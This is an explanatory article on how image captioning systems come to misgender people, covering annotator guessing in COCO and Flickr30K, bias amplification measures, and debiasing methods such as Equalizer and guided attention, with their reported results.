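# Gender errors in automatic image descriptions, and why free-text output is hard to audit

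## How a captioning system comes to name a person's gender

An image captioning system takes a photograph and produces a sentence describing it, such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard". Search engines can index pictures by these captions, but the use researchers mention most often is describing pictures to people who are blind or have low vision.

English speakers often use a gendered noun when they describe a photograph of a person. Most research on gender errors uses COCO, a public set of photographs with captions written by people. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 200,000 words for people in COCO's training captions, over half of them gendered. A system trained on those captions learns to use gendered words too. It cannot know how the people in a picture describe themselves, so researchers use perceived gender, the gender that annotators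 assign from appearance. Nearly all the datasets allow only "man" and "woman". A gender error is a caption that gives a person a gender other than the one in the dataset's label.

These errors mostly affect women. Burns and colleagues further trained a standard captioning model on COCO images of men and women and found that it gave the wrong gender for 34% of the images labelled "woman" and 4% of those labelled "man". Some of that gap comes from how captioning systems work, and much of it comes from the captions they are trained on.

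### From image to sentence

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, joined two neural networks in a way that set the pattern for later systems. An image encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. A language model then writes the caption one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image and on the words already written. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these steps:

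p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

During training, the system receives photographs with captions that people wrote, and an algorithm adjusts the networks to make those captions more probable. This procedure has no special rule for gender. If the annotator wrote "man", training counts "man" as the correct next word, whatever the annotator's reason for writing it.

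Because the word for the person usually comes near the start, it also affects the rest of the caption. Bhargava (2019) reports in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* that the words "a man in a" occur 2,658 times in COCO's training captions, and that the next word is "suit" in 433 of those cases. A model trained on COCO produced "a man in a suit and tie standing in a bathroom" for a photograph with no suit or tie.

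Systems built up to about 2022 kept the two-part design and improved the parts. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) introduced models that weight different regions of the image as they generate each word. VinVL, the system that Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) studied in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, also gives the language model a list of labels for what the encoder has detected. Developers trained these systems specifically for captioning, very often on COCO.

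Vision-language models now do most captioning. They are general models that take images and text and answer in text, so the user has to ask for a caption. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) describe the output as depending on the image, an instruction and, optionally, a few example images with their captions. The wording of the request and the choice of examples can therefore change the odds of "man", which was impossible in a system that took only a picture. The training data has also changed, from captions that paid annotators wrote to enormous collections of images and text from the web. *Uncurated Image Text Datasets* (2023) argues that this change may be worsening social bias, which was already present in small hand-annotated sets. The basic step is still the same as in 2014: the model produces one word, or piece of a word, at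 a time, given the input and what it has written so far.

### Annotators who guess

COCO has 123,287 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, each with five captions written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) lists the instructions those workers received, which include no rule about gender. The workers were told to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out proper names, unimportant details and anything that might have happened before or after.

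A stricter instruction might not have helped much. Annotators for Flickr30K, a similar set of about 30,000 photographs, were told not to make unfounded assumptions about what was going on. Van Miltenburg (2016) examined their descriptions in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*. One photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Four of its five descriptions, including "A worker is being scolded by her boss", contain details that nobody could see in the photograph. Van Miltenburg calls these unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six kinds, such as guesses about people's jobs or how they are related. People also tend to mention gender when it goes against expectation, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse", a separate habit called marking. Van Miltenburg points out that a single example of marking proves little, since someone who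 writes "a girls basketball game" may just be giving a helpful detail.

Bhargava found annotators guessing at gender throughout COCO, though it is not among van Miltenburg's six kinds of inference. One photograph shows a distant snowboarder with an obscured face. Two annotators wrote "woman", one "man", one "guy", and the fifth "snowboarder". Bhargava counted 615 training images in which all five captions describe a single person but disagree about that person's gender.

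When annotators share an expectation about a person's gender, their guesses agree and look like knowledge, so the guessing is harder to detect than when they disagree. For a blurred rider doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For a figure bundled up in bed, three chose "woman" or "girl". "Man", "woman" and "girl" are unsupported gender words here, meaning gendered words for a person whose gender the image does not show, whether or not the guess is right. Bhargava had the impression that guesses of "man" far outnumber guesses of "woman", but could not quantify this because nobody had marked the images in which gender is impossible to tell.

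Two of Bhargava's counts support this. In 77 images, four annotators used a female word and one used a male word, while in 47 images four used a male word and one used a female word. If the majority was right, annotators mistook women for men more often than men for women, even though COCO has far fewer women. The second count covers images where at least four captions give the same gender and none contradicts it. One annotator used a neutral word such as "person" in 39% of the male images and 31% of the female ones. Bhargava takes this to mean that people mention gender more readily when they see a woman. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that some of the "male" images show figures nobody could make out, and four annotators guessed "man" while one declined to guess.

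Researchers also score a system's output against the same human-written captions, called reference captions, so a system gets credit for reproducing the annotators' guesses.

### Counting men and women in COCO

COCO's makers labelled people only as "person", so researchers studying gender in it need another source of labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used the captions. They labelled an image "woman" if at least one of its five captions contained "woman" and none contained "man". They used the reverse rule for "man" and excluded images whose captions contained both words. In the set that Burns and colleagues used, which follows this rule, men outnumber women by about three to one. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, applied the same idea with longer lists of gendered words and got 30,541 male and 11,781 female images, or 2.6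 to one. Almost two thirds of the images they examined received no label.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) annotated gender directly in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. They took the people in COCO's validation images who appear large enough to judge and had three annotators label each one as male, female or unsure. Of 28,315 people, the majority label was male for 47.4%, female for 23.7% and unsure for 26.6%. Contradictory labels were most common for children, people with obscured faces, and people whose looks go against a stereotype, such as women with short hair. The researchers labeled whole images mostly by the largest person in each, which gave 47.4% male and 21.0% female images, a ratio of about 2.25 to one.

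The imbalance appears under every labeling rule, but its size varies. The ratio is highest when the label comes from captions, which is what we would expect if annotators write "man" for figures they cannot make out. This is suggestive at best, because the 2021 annotators saw a different selection of images.

The caption rule had labelled 5,413 of the images that Dora Zhao and colleagues examined. Their annotators agreed with 66.3% of those labels and contradicted only 1.4%. For the remaining 32.3%, the annotators could not reliably assign a single gender, for example because the person was too small or because the picture contained people of both genders. When a captioning system is counted as wrong for disagreeing with one of these unsupported labels, both the label and the system's output may be guesses.

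### Kitchens and snowboards

Surroundings help a captioning system identify most things. A small object next to a computer, for example, is probably a mouse. This shortcut becomes a problem with gender because it partly works there too. The COCO dataset has about three men for every woman overall, but Burns and colleagues found almost as many women as men in images with a kitchen, while snowboards, skateboards and motorcycles appear mostly with men. A model can therefore lower its average error by using the surroundings to guess a person's gender.

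Smith and colleagues measured how much the surroundings give away. They blacked out every person in the COCO images and trained a classifier to predict the gender label from what remained. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen image of one gender above a randomly chosen image of the other, so that guessing gives 50%. With people blacked out the classifier reached 63.4%, and with people visible an image classifier reached 71.9%. More than half of the advantage over guessing survived the removal of the person. (The black boxes still give away how large the person is and where they stand, so not all of this is background.)

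Captioning models trained on COCO can pick a gender word from a person's surroundings. Bhargava shows a woman on a bicycle captioned as "a man riding a bike with a dog on the back", and a man captioned as "a woman standing in a kitchen with a dog". Counting errors misses the cases where the surroundings lead to the right word. Burns and colleagues trained a model called Equalizer to base the gender word on the person rather than the surroundings.

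### Bias amplification

A model that only copied the imbalances in its training data would still make plenty of mistakes, but many models exaggerate those imbalances. In this effect, called bias amplification, the model's output links a gender with an object or activity more strongly than the training data does.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues gave the idea a formula. For an activity such as cooking, the bias toward women is

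b(cooking, woman) = count(cooking, woman) / [count(cooking, woman) + count(cooking, man)]

Researchers compute this score on the training data and again on the model's output for new images. If the score is above one half in the training data and higher still in the output, the model has amplified the bias. In their example, cooking goes from 0.66 to 0.84. The model's overall figure is the average change across every object or activity that leans toward a gender. It was 0.036 for a model that labelled objects and gender in COCO images. About two thirds of the objects showed amplification, and the most lopsided ones showed more. That model only assigned labels, but captions show amplification too. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, Burns and colleagues found male words in 40% of those written by humans and 81% of those written by their standard model. They also count neutral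 words such as "person" in the denominator.

Amplification can arise even in a model that has learned its data perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators caption many photographs of snowboarders so covered up that nobody can tell their gender. They write "man" in 60% of the captions, "woman" in 15% and "person" in 25%, and a model learns exactly these probabilities. If the model always picks the most likely word, it writes "man" every time. If it samples, drawing each word at random according to its probability, it writes "man" 60% of the time, as the annotators did.

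The score above ignores "person", so the annotators' captions score 60/75, or 0.80, for bias toward men. The model that picks the most likely word scores 1.00, an amplification of 0.20. The sampling model scores 0.80, so it doesn't amplify the bias.

Sampling spreads the errors across both genders but barely reduces their number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 snowboarders are women. The likeliest-word model gets those 30 wrong. The sampling model calls 18 of the 30 women "man" and 10 or 11 of the 70 men "woman", which comes to 28 or 29 errors. In 75 of its 100 captions, the sampling model still guesses, using a gender word that the image does not support, so a model can guess this often even with no bias amplification.

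Research systems mostly look for a probable sentence rather than sampling one. Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a set of the most probable partial sentences (20 in their case) and extends those. Xiang and colleagues had six recent vision-language models choose the most likely word at each step, a method called greedy decoding. Neither method preserves the proportions in the training captions. Bhargava found an example outside gender prediction. COCO training captions that mention both a man and a woman use a phrase like "a man and a woman" about half the time, but a model trained on COCO used such a phrase in 89 of 95 captions.

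In real models, unlike the invented one, the odds change with every image, and training may exaggerate a pattern before decoding begins. Decoding therefore probably accounts for only part of the exaggeration. It matters most when the image doesn't make the person's gender clear, because a small lead for "man" is then enough for the model to choose that word.

### Four faults, and why a classifier is easier to check

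In another invented photograph, a woman is tightening the binding on a snowboard with a screwdriver, and her helmet and goggles hide her face. The dataset's label is "woman".

- "A man fixes a snowboard" gives the wrong gender.
- "A woman fixes a snowboard" matches the label, but "woman" is an unsupported gender word, because nothing visible in the picture justifies it.
- "A woman poses with her snowboard" adds a stereotype elsewhere in the sentence, turning a repair into a pose.
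- "A snowboard lying in the snow" leaves the person out, and the screwdriver too.

One caption can have several of these faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place. "A person poses with a snowboard" has no gendered words but still describes the person as posing. Omissions are the easiest fault to overlook, because every short caption has to leave out nearly everything. If a system mentioned a soccer ball only when the person next to it looked masculine, an example given by Wang and colleagues, no individual caption would be false.

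A gender classifier is much simpler to audit. It takes a picture of a person and returns "man" or "woman", so a tester can put the counts in a two-by-two table and read off the error rate for each gender. Captioning systems have an open vocabulary, meaning they can produce any word, so nobody can list their outputs in advance. *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) reports 19,634 different labels for people in Flickr30K's descriptions alone. Researchers usually search captions for a fixed list of male and female terms instead. This catches gender errors fairly well, apart from misspellings and rare words, but on its own it catches none of the other three faults.

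Neutral captions also complicate the error rate, a problem that doesn't arise with a two-answer classifier. Burns et al. and Xiang et al. don't count them as errors, which is sensible for a snowboarder in goggles. But a model that wrote "person" for everyone would then have an error rate of zero, so Xiang et al. also report the reveal rate, the share of captions that state a gender. The treatment of neutral captions changes the results considerably. The standard model that gave the wrong gender for 34% of the "woman" images wrote neutral captions for another 20%. Among only the captions that state a gender, its error rate on women rises to 42%.

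Reading the captions by hand removes the need for a word list. In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) did this for 1,014 captions from a model trained on Flickr30K. They sorted the mistakes into 20 types and recorded 98 gender errors. A second annotator labeled 79 captions that both annotators had judged to be wrong, and the two agreed on only a little over half of the error types. Van Miltenburg and Elliott point out that a bad sentence can often be corrected in more than one way, and the name of the error depends on which correction the reader has in mind.

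## Training the model to look at the person

Burns and colleagues built Equalizer in 2018 to base its gender words on the person rather than the surroundings. They also wanted it to write "person" more often when someone is too far away or too covered up for their gender to be clear.

Equalizer is now mainly of historical interest. It modified a captioning model from 2014, and when Xiang and colleagues had six recent vision-language models caption COCO images, the error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

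### Two added losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In captioning, the ordinary loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word the annotator wrote. Equalizer keeps this loss and adds two more. Burns and colleagues added them to Show and Tell, but they could be added to other captioning models.

The Appearance Confusion Loss needs copies of the training images with the people covered up. COCO comes with a mask for each person, which marks the pixels that belong to them, and Burns and colleagues filled those pixels with the image's average colour. At each point where the annotator wrote "man" or "woman", the loss is

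absolute value of [ p(woman | masked image, earlier words) − p(man | masked image, earlier words) ]

This is zero when the two words are equally likely. The model still gets the ordinary loss on the masked image for all the other words in the caption, so it keeps learning to mention visible objects such as the dog or the frisbee. Burns and colleagues also hoped this would teach the model to recognise a frisbee without relying on the gender of the person throwing it.

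The Appearance Confusion Loss is at its minimum whenever "man" and "woman" are equally likely, whether that means 50% each or close to 0% each. It is the ordinary loss that pushes the model towards "person". On masked images, that loss still rewards the model for writing "person" where an annotator did, but no longer rewards it for writing "man" or "woman".

The Confident Loss uses the original image, with the person visible. Where the annotator wrote "woman", it is

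p(man | image, earlier words) / [ p(woman | image, earlier words) + ε ]

and where the annotator wrote "man", the two words swap places. The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The loss is small when the model clearly prefers the annotator's gender word to the opposite one.

Because the loss is a ratio, it puts no limit on the probability of "person". Burns and colleagues give the example of a "woman" image for which the model assigns 0.5 to "woman", 0.2 to "man" and 0.3 to "person". Ignoring ε, the loss is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A far less confident model that assigns 0.10 to "woman", 0.04 to "man" and 0.86 to "person" would get the same loss.

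Equalizer trains on a weighted sum of the three:

total loss = ordinary loss + 10 × Appearance Confusion Loss + Confident Loss

Both added losses use only the words "man" and "woman". Longer lists, with words such as "girl", "guy" and "bride", made little difference to the results.

Burns and colleagues wanted the model to be confident when the image contains evidence of gender, but the Confident Loss applies wherever an annotator wrote "man" or "woman". Bhargava found that annotators often wrote those words for people whose gender nobody could see. If an annotator guessed "man" for a snowboarder in goggles, the Confident Loss pushes the model to favor "man" too. The masked images don't cover these cases because they hide the person entirely. For a visible person whose gender is unclear, Equalizer depends on annotators who wrote "person" and on whatever carries over from the masked images.

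### How much of the gain is correction

Burns and colleagues started from a Show and Tell model already trained on all of COCO. They trained several versions of it further on the images that the caption rule labels "man" or "woman". The standard version used only the ordinary loss. A "balanced" version was trained on the images of women more often, so that both genders appeared equally often. An "upweighted" version multiplied the ordinary loss by ten wherever the annotator's word was "man" or "woman". They used two test sets, one with COCO's usual three men to every woman and one with 500 images each of men and women.

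On the skewed test set, the error rate fell from 12.83% with the standard model to 7.02% with Equalizer. On the balanced set it fell from 19.30% to 8.10%. Since neutral captions don't count as errors, the breakdown by gender, which Burns and colleagues report for the skewed set, is more informative (all figures are percentages of captions):

| Model | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
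|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.28 | 34.11 | 19.61 | 75.05 | 4.23 | 20.72 |
| Balanced | 47.67 | 33.80 | 18.54 | 75.89 | 4.38 | 19.72 |
| Upweighted | 60.59 | 29.82 | 9.58 | 87.84 | 6.98 | 5.17 |
| Confident Loss only | 56.18 | 16.02 | 27.81 | 67.58 | 4.15 | 28.26 |
| Equalizer | 57.38 | 12.99 | 29.63 | 59.02 | 4.61 | 36.37 |

For women, wrong captions fell by 21 points, while correct captions rose by 11 and neutral ones by 10. In net terms, a little over half of the improvement came from correct captions and the rest from captions that named no gender, though some captions may have gone from correct to neutral while others went from wrong to correct. The 11-point rise looks like a real gain in accuracy. Writing "person" more often cannot produce extra correct captions, and the share of men the model called women barely moved, so it did not simply start writing "woman" more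 often for everyone.

For men there was no correction at all. Correct captions fell by 16 points, and nearly all of that went to neutral ones.

Equalizer made fewer errors than the standard model on the skewed test set, but it also wrote fewer correct captions. Out of every 100 captions, the standard model wrote about 67 correct, 13 wrong and 20 neutral, while Equalizer wrote about 59 correct, 7 wrong and 34 neutral. Men make up about 71% of this test set (the share implied by the reported error rates), so the drop in correct captions for men strongly affects the total. With equal numbers of men and women, the same rates would give a smaller fall, from about 61 correct captions to 58.

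Among captions that state a gender, the error rate for women still falls sharply, from 42% to 18%, while the rate for men rises from 5% to 7%.

Whether the extra neutral captions are errors depends on which images they describe. Burns and colleagues checked this by relabelling images as "gender neutral" when fewer than a chosen number of the five annotators had mentioned gender. Equalizer did worse than the other models when a single mention was enough to label an image "man" or "woman", because it wrote "person" too often, but it did better when the label required a majority of annotators. This suggests that at least some of its neutral captions describe images for which most annotators also left out gender.

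Equalizer sometimes uses neutral words even when a person's gender is clear. In an earlier abstract on the model, Burns and colleagues report results for images where at least four of the five annotators had used a gender word. On those images, neutral captions for men rose from 8.1% to 18.5%. They also show an image where Equalizer wrote "person" although the person's gender was clear and the model was using the right part of the image. Agreement among annotators is an imperfect guide to whether gender is clear, because they often make the same guess. A better check would count neutral captions separately for images where human judges find the person's gender clear and those where they find it unclear, as *BioPro* (2025) does for a newer method with the same two aims.

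Most of the fall in errors came from the Confident Loss, which on its own brought the error rate on the skewed set down to 7.57%. The effect of the Appearance Confusion Loss alone is less certain, because the conference version of the paper gives an error rate of 12.38% and a later version gives 9.62%. Adding it to the Confident Loss reduced wrong captions for women by another 3 percentage points, but also reduced correct captions for men by almost 9. A developer who cared about both results might reasonably have used the Confident Loss alone.

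The supplement to *Women also Snowboard* breaks the errors down by object. The error rate fell from 27.7% to 18.1% in images with kitchens and from 30.3% to 17.6% in images with umbrellas. It rose slightly in images with snowboards, from 7.3% to 8.1%, and from 7.2% to 11.3% in baseball images. Most people in the snowboard and baseball images are men, so a model that defaults to "man" makes few errors there. We would expect these increases if Equalizer relies less on that default.

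Equalizer also scored slightly lower than the standard model on METEOR, which compares generated captions with reference captions (24.3 against 25.2). Burns and colleagues suggest that the metric may penalise "person" when the annotators wrote "man" or "woman". If so, part of the drop reflects the annotators' word choices, including their guesses about gender.

### Why balancing the data barely helped

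Training the model on equal numbers of men and women, a much simpler remedy, barely changed its error rate. The model trained this way had an error rate of 12.85% on the skewed test set, against 12.83% for the standard model, and 18.30% on the balanced test set, against 19.30%. Burns and colleagues suggest that word pairings were still unbalanced even though the totals for men and women were equal.

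For example, suppose a training set has three men for every woman overall. Its snowboard images show 90 men and 10 women, and its kitchen images show 50 of each. To balance the totals, a researcher uses every image of a woman three times. The snowboard images now count as 90 men and 30 women, so "man" is still the best guess. The kitchen images now count as 50 men and 150 women, so "woman" becomes the best guess in a setting that used to favor neither word. The model can still do well without using the person's appearance.

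In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried balancing every object separately, using a model that labels objects in COCO images and isn't asked to name anyone's gender. They removed images until each object appeared about equally often with men and women, which cut the training set from 22,826 images to 6,156. Then they measured how well a second program could guess a person's gender from the model's object labels. For comparison, they repeated the test with human labels, adding random mistakes to match the model's accuracy. Guesses from the model's labels were more accurate than guesses from the human labels, by 9.93 percentage points before balancing and 10.37 after it.

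Tianlu Wang and colleagues think the reason is that nobody can balance a dataset for features it doesn't label. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object. In their example, a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children, who aren't labelled, often appear in the cooking pictures. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, a model that connects children with cooking will still predict cooking more often for women. Balancing is harder still for captions, because their vocabulary covers far more than 80 kinds of object.

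Increasing the penalty for getting gender words wrong didn't solve the problem either. The model trained this way produced correct captions most often for both genders, but it still described 30% of the women as men. It mainly made neutral captions rare, so some captions that would have said "person" became correct and others became errors.

### The pointing test

A model can write the right gender for a bad reason. Burns and colleagues show a man on a tennis court whom both the standard model and Equalizer correctly call "a man", but the part of the picture that most influenced the standard model's choice of this word was not the man. They wanted Equalizer to be "right for the right reasons", so they needed a way to check which part of an image a gender word depends on.

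Burns and colleagues used two methods to draw heat maps of how much each part of an image contributed to the word "man" or "woman". Grad-CAM works inside the network and estimates the contribution of each cell in an 8-by-8 grid. The other method, which works from outside the network, divides the image into a 10-by-10 grid, blanks out one cell at a time and records how far the word's probability falls.

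In the pointing test, a model scores a hit if the hottest point of the heat map lies inside the person's mask. Every model received the human-written caption, so all the heat maps were for the same words. With Grad-CAM, the standard model scored 37.0% and Equalizer 47.5%; a randomly chosen point would score 21.0%. With blanked-out cells, the standard model scored 42.8% and Equalizer 53.7%; a random point would score 21.3%.

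These are modest scores for a model designed to look at the person. By the Grad-CAM measure, the hottest point was still off the person more than half the time. The test itself may account for some of these misses, because a person who fills a small part of the picture can easily fall between cells in an 8-by-8 grid, and the test counts only the single hottest point. But the same limits apply to the standard model, so the improvement of about 11 points is more trustworthy than either score.

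Burns and colleagues also ran a more direct check by covering the people in the test images. An ideal model would then write "man" and "woman" equally often. Equalizer wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". The version with only the Confident Loss wrote it 3.45 times as often, and the standard model's ratio was higher still. The added losses weakened the influence of the background, or of a general tendency to write "man", but did not remove it.

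### Tests that break the usual pairings

A model that guesses gender from the setting can do well on an ordinary test set, because researchers usually split a dataset at random, so the training and test images both show men with snowboards. Burns and colleagues' balanced test set had equal numbers of men and women, but the men could still be on snowboards and the women in kitchens. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2021), Tang, Du and colleagues rearranged COCO to remove this advantage. The result, COCO-GB, has two versions.

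COCO-GB V1 is a test set of 500 images of women and 500 of men, chosen so that each kind of object appears about equally often with women and men. The average object appears with a man 65% of the time in COCO's training images and 52% of the time in V1. Developers can test an existing model on V1 if they trained it on the usual split.

For COCO-GB V2, Tang and colleagues moved images that go against the usual pairings of gender and object, such as women with skateboards, into the test set, starting with the objects that had the greatest gender imbalance. A model trained on the remaining images therefore learns one set of pairings and is tested on roughly the opposite set.

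As in the earlier studies, the gender labels came from captions, though only for images with a single person. Three people checked 400 of the labels and confirmed 92% of those for women and 95% of those for men. For most of the rest, they could not tell the person's gender from the image.

Tang and colleagues first tested a range of existing captioning models. The average error rate was 7.7% on the ordinary test set and 12.1% on V1. On V1, the models gave the wrong gender for an average of 16.7% of women and 7.7% of men. The AdapAtt model had the worst result for women, labeling 26.8% of them as men.

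Part of this increase comes from V1's larger share of women, because the models make more errors on women in any setting. AdapAtt's results allow a rough estimate of how much. Its overall error rate was 5.5% on the ordinary test and 15.3% on V1. If a quarter of the people in the ordinary test are women, as in COCO generally, AdapAtt's V1 error rates for each gender would have produced an overall error rate of about 9.6% on that test. The change of setting probably explains the rise of about 4 points from 5.5% to 9.6%, and the larger share of women explains the rest, from 9.6% to 15.3%.

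The usual quality scores showed none of this. On CIDEr, another measure of similarity to the reference captions, AdapAtt beat a simpler model that mislabeled only 14.8% of women as men. Tang and colleagues also tested four models trained directly to raise their CIDEr scores. In three of them, errors on women rose by about 5 points on average. In the fourth, errors on women fell, but errors on men rose.

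Two of the models also received the output of a separate object detector and did much better, with an error rate of about 9% on women. Neither had special training on gender. A good part of the problem in 2021 seems to have been that captioning models were not very good at recognizing people in images.

### Guided attention

Tang and colleagues' remedy has the same goal as Equalizer but doesn't need a mask for every training image. It works with attention models, the kind that *Show, Attend and Tell* introduced. The weights these models give to image regions when generating "man" or "woman" indicate which parts of the image they used for that word.

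During training, the model processes each image twice. First, it writes a caption normally, and the training program records which regions had high weights for the gender word. The program then erases those regions and gives the model the altered image with a target caption that uses neutral words in place of gendered ones, so "a man with a laptop" becomes "a person with a laptop".

Suppose the model used the laptop to decide on "man". The second image then no longer contains the laptop, so the model has difficulty producing the word "laptop" and the loss is high. If the model used the man instead, the laptop is still there and the neutral caption is easier to produce. Over many images, this pushes the attention for gender words away from objects and towards people. It also trains the model to write "person" when the evidence for a gender is missing.

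A second version adds person masks for 10% of the training images and penalises attention outside the person. Tang and colleagues applied both versions to the model from *Show, Attend and Tell*. The results, again as percentages of captions, were:

| Test and model | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1, standard | 53.2 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 62.7 | 4.4 | 32.9 |
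| V1, guided attention | 62.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 77.3 | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| V1, guided attention and some masks | 64.1 | 13.1 | 22.8 | 75.3 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| V2, standard | 51.6 | 28.3 | 20.1 | 77.9 | 4.9 | 17.1 |
| V2, guided attention | 67.1 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 68.9 | 10.7 | 20.3 |
| V2, guided attention and some masks | 69.1 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 71.4 | 8.1 | 20.5 |

On V1, nearly all the improvement for women came from wrong captions becoming correct. Wrong captions fell by 8 points without masks and by 12 with them, while neutral captions hardly changed. Correct captions for men also rose. This is a better tradeoff than Equalizer's, but the two studies used different base models and test sets, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

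On V2, errors on women still fell a lot, but guided attention alone more than doubled errors on men, from 4.9% to 10.7%. The standard model's 4.9% is surprisingly low, since V2 tends to put men in settings that the training images pair with women. If the setting alone explained the errors, the model should have called many more of these men women. This suggests that the standard model also leaned towards "man" whatever the setting, which kept its errors on men low, and that guided attention weakened this lean.

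Tang and colleagues repeated the two simpler remedies on V1 and got results similar to those of Burns and colleagues. After further training on 4,000 images of each gender, the model still described 24.3% of women as men. Multiplying the loss on gender words by ten raised the share of correct captions for women to 70.6%, but 26.4% were still wrong and hardly any were neutral.

They also ran the pointing test, using the attention weights as the heat map. The standard model scored 61.1%, guided attention 64.2%, and guided attention with some masks 64.7%. These gains are small next to the fall in errors, and results from another version of the model cast further doubt on the link between attention to the person and getting the gender right. That version used only the masks and the penalty for attention outside the person. It placed 29.0% of its attention on the person, compared with 25.6% for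 guided attention without masks, yet it described 21.1% of the women as men, compared with 16.9%.

### What counts as the person

Equalizer needs a mask for every person in its training images. COCO has them, but most collections of captioned images do not, and Tang and colleagues considered it infeasible to draw them for a large dataset. Burns and colleagues suggested using a person detector instead, which would introduce the detector's mistakes. Guided attention can work without masks, but needs heat maps for individual words and a list of gendered words to replace. Both methods also require retraining, so they can't help someone who can only send pictures to a company's model and read the answers.

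Masking people also hides less about their gender than it appears to. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict COCO's gender labels from altered images and scored them by AUC, where guessing gives 50%. The score was 79.6% when people were masked out as in Equalizer's training, and 70.8% when a plain rectangle covered each person, so the mask's outline probably reveals a good deal about gender. The score was 74.8% with only the outline on a blank background, which Meister and colleagues attribute to cues such as clothing and hair length.

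They take this as evidence against trying to hide gender from models at all. That seems too strong as an objection to Equalizer, which uses masked images to train the model to ignore such cues. But the evidence does show that there are many of these cues, which may help explain why Equalizer still wrote "man" twice as often as "woman" when the people were masked.

A more basic problem is that a person's appearance includes many things linked to gender only by convention. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that Equalizer can use a dress to decide on "woman", and that this may not be appropriate for every application. Tang and colleagues show their standard model describing a woman as a man because of her tie, which they count as misleading context. But a tie lies within the outline of the person wearing it, so a heat map that peaks on the tie can pass the pointing test, and Equalizer's masks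 don't separate the tie from the face.

The added losses also act mainly on the gender word. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) found that Equalizer made the rest of the sentence more stereotyped even as gender errors fell.

Posture causes similar trouble. Meister and colleagues reduced each person in COCO to 17 points marking body positions, with no clothes, face or background, and a classifier still scored 64.8% at predicting gender. The score fell to 58.0% when they centred the figures and made them all the same size, so some of it had come from the figures' size and position in the frame. The classifier most strongly associated men with active poses, such as jumping or playing a sport, and women mostly with standing still. A captioning model that learned the same pattern could call a woman "a man" because she was jumping, and it would still pass the pointing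 test because it was looking at the person.

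## Measuring stereotypes in the rest of the sentence

A captioning system can get a person's gender right and still describe women and men differently. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, show a photograph of a woman that a standard model captioned "a man standing in front of a market selling bananas". Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues built to base gender words on the person in the image, wrote "a woman in a red dress is holding an umbrella". This caption leaves out the market, and Wang and Russakovsky list it among those in which Equalizer corrected the gender but introduced biased errors.

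This counts as an improvement under a gender error rate. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia object that such measures check only one word of the sentence. They proposed LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), a score based on the whole caption. Later studies have also used LIC. For example, *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) uses it to test captioning models trained on generated images.

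### Counting words that appear together

The 2017 formula for bias amplification includes the objects and activities that appear with the gender word. In one set of photographs that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues used, for example, 40% of the people serving were men. In the output of a model trained on that set, the share fell to 12%.

The formula was written for models that choose from a fixed set of labels, and it works badly on sentences. Hirota and colleagues point out that it treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated. If a model describes women cooking in many different ways, the stereotype is spread over many separate counts, some too small to use. When Hirota and colleagues adapted the formula to captions, they started with the 1,000 most common words and ended up with 290. The formula also counts "a man is not cooking" as a man cooking.

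Wang and Russakovsky found faults that affect labels too. In COCO, 56% of the images with ovens show men. The 2017 formula links ovens with men because that share is above half. But men appear in about 71% of all the images, so ovens are actually linked with women. The model exaggerated this link, lowering men's share of oven images by 10 percentage points in its output, and the formula scored that as a reduction in bias.

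The problem was different for keyboards. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's output. The model might have been calling people near keyboards "man", or reporting keyboards that weren't there in images of men. Wang and Russakovsky compared the output with what the images contained and found that the fault was in the gender labels. The model labelled 78% of the people in keyboard images as men, and in images of men it reported keyboards less often than they appeared.

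Their directional version of the formula keeps these two effects apart:

gender → object: change = P(model names object | gender in image) − P(object in image | gender in image)

object → gender: change = P(model names gender | object in image) − P(gender in image | object in image)

If a gender and an object appear together more often than chance would predict, the change keeps its sign; if they appear together less often, the sign is flipped. The score is the average over all pairs. The chance level accounts for the surplus of men, which solves the problem with ovens.

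Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the 2017 model labelled 75.6% of the images "man" when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the model's cutoff so that the two percentages matched, amplification measured by the old formula dropped from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the measured amplification had come from the model's general tendency to choose "man" too often.

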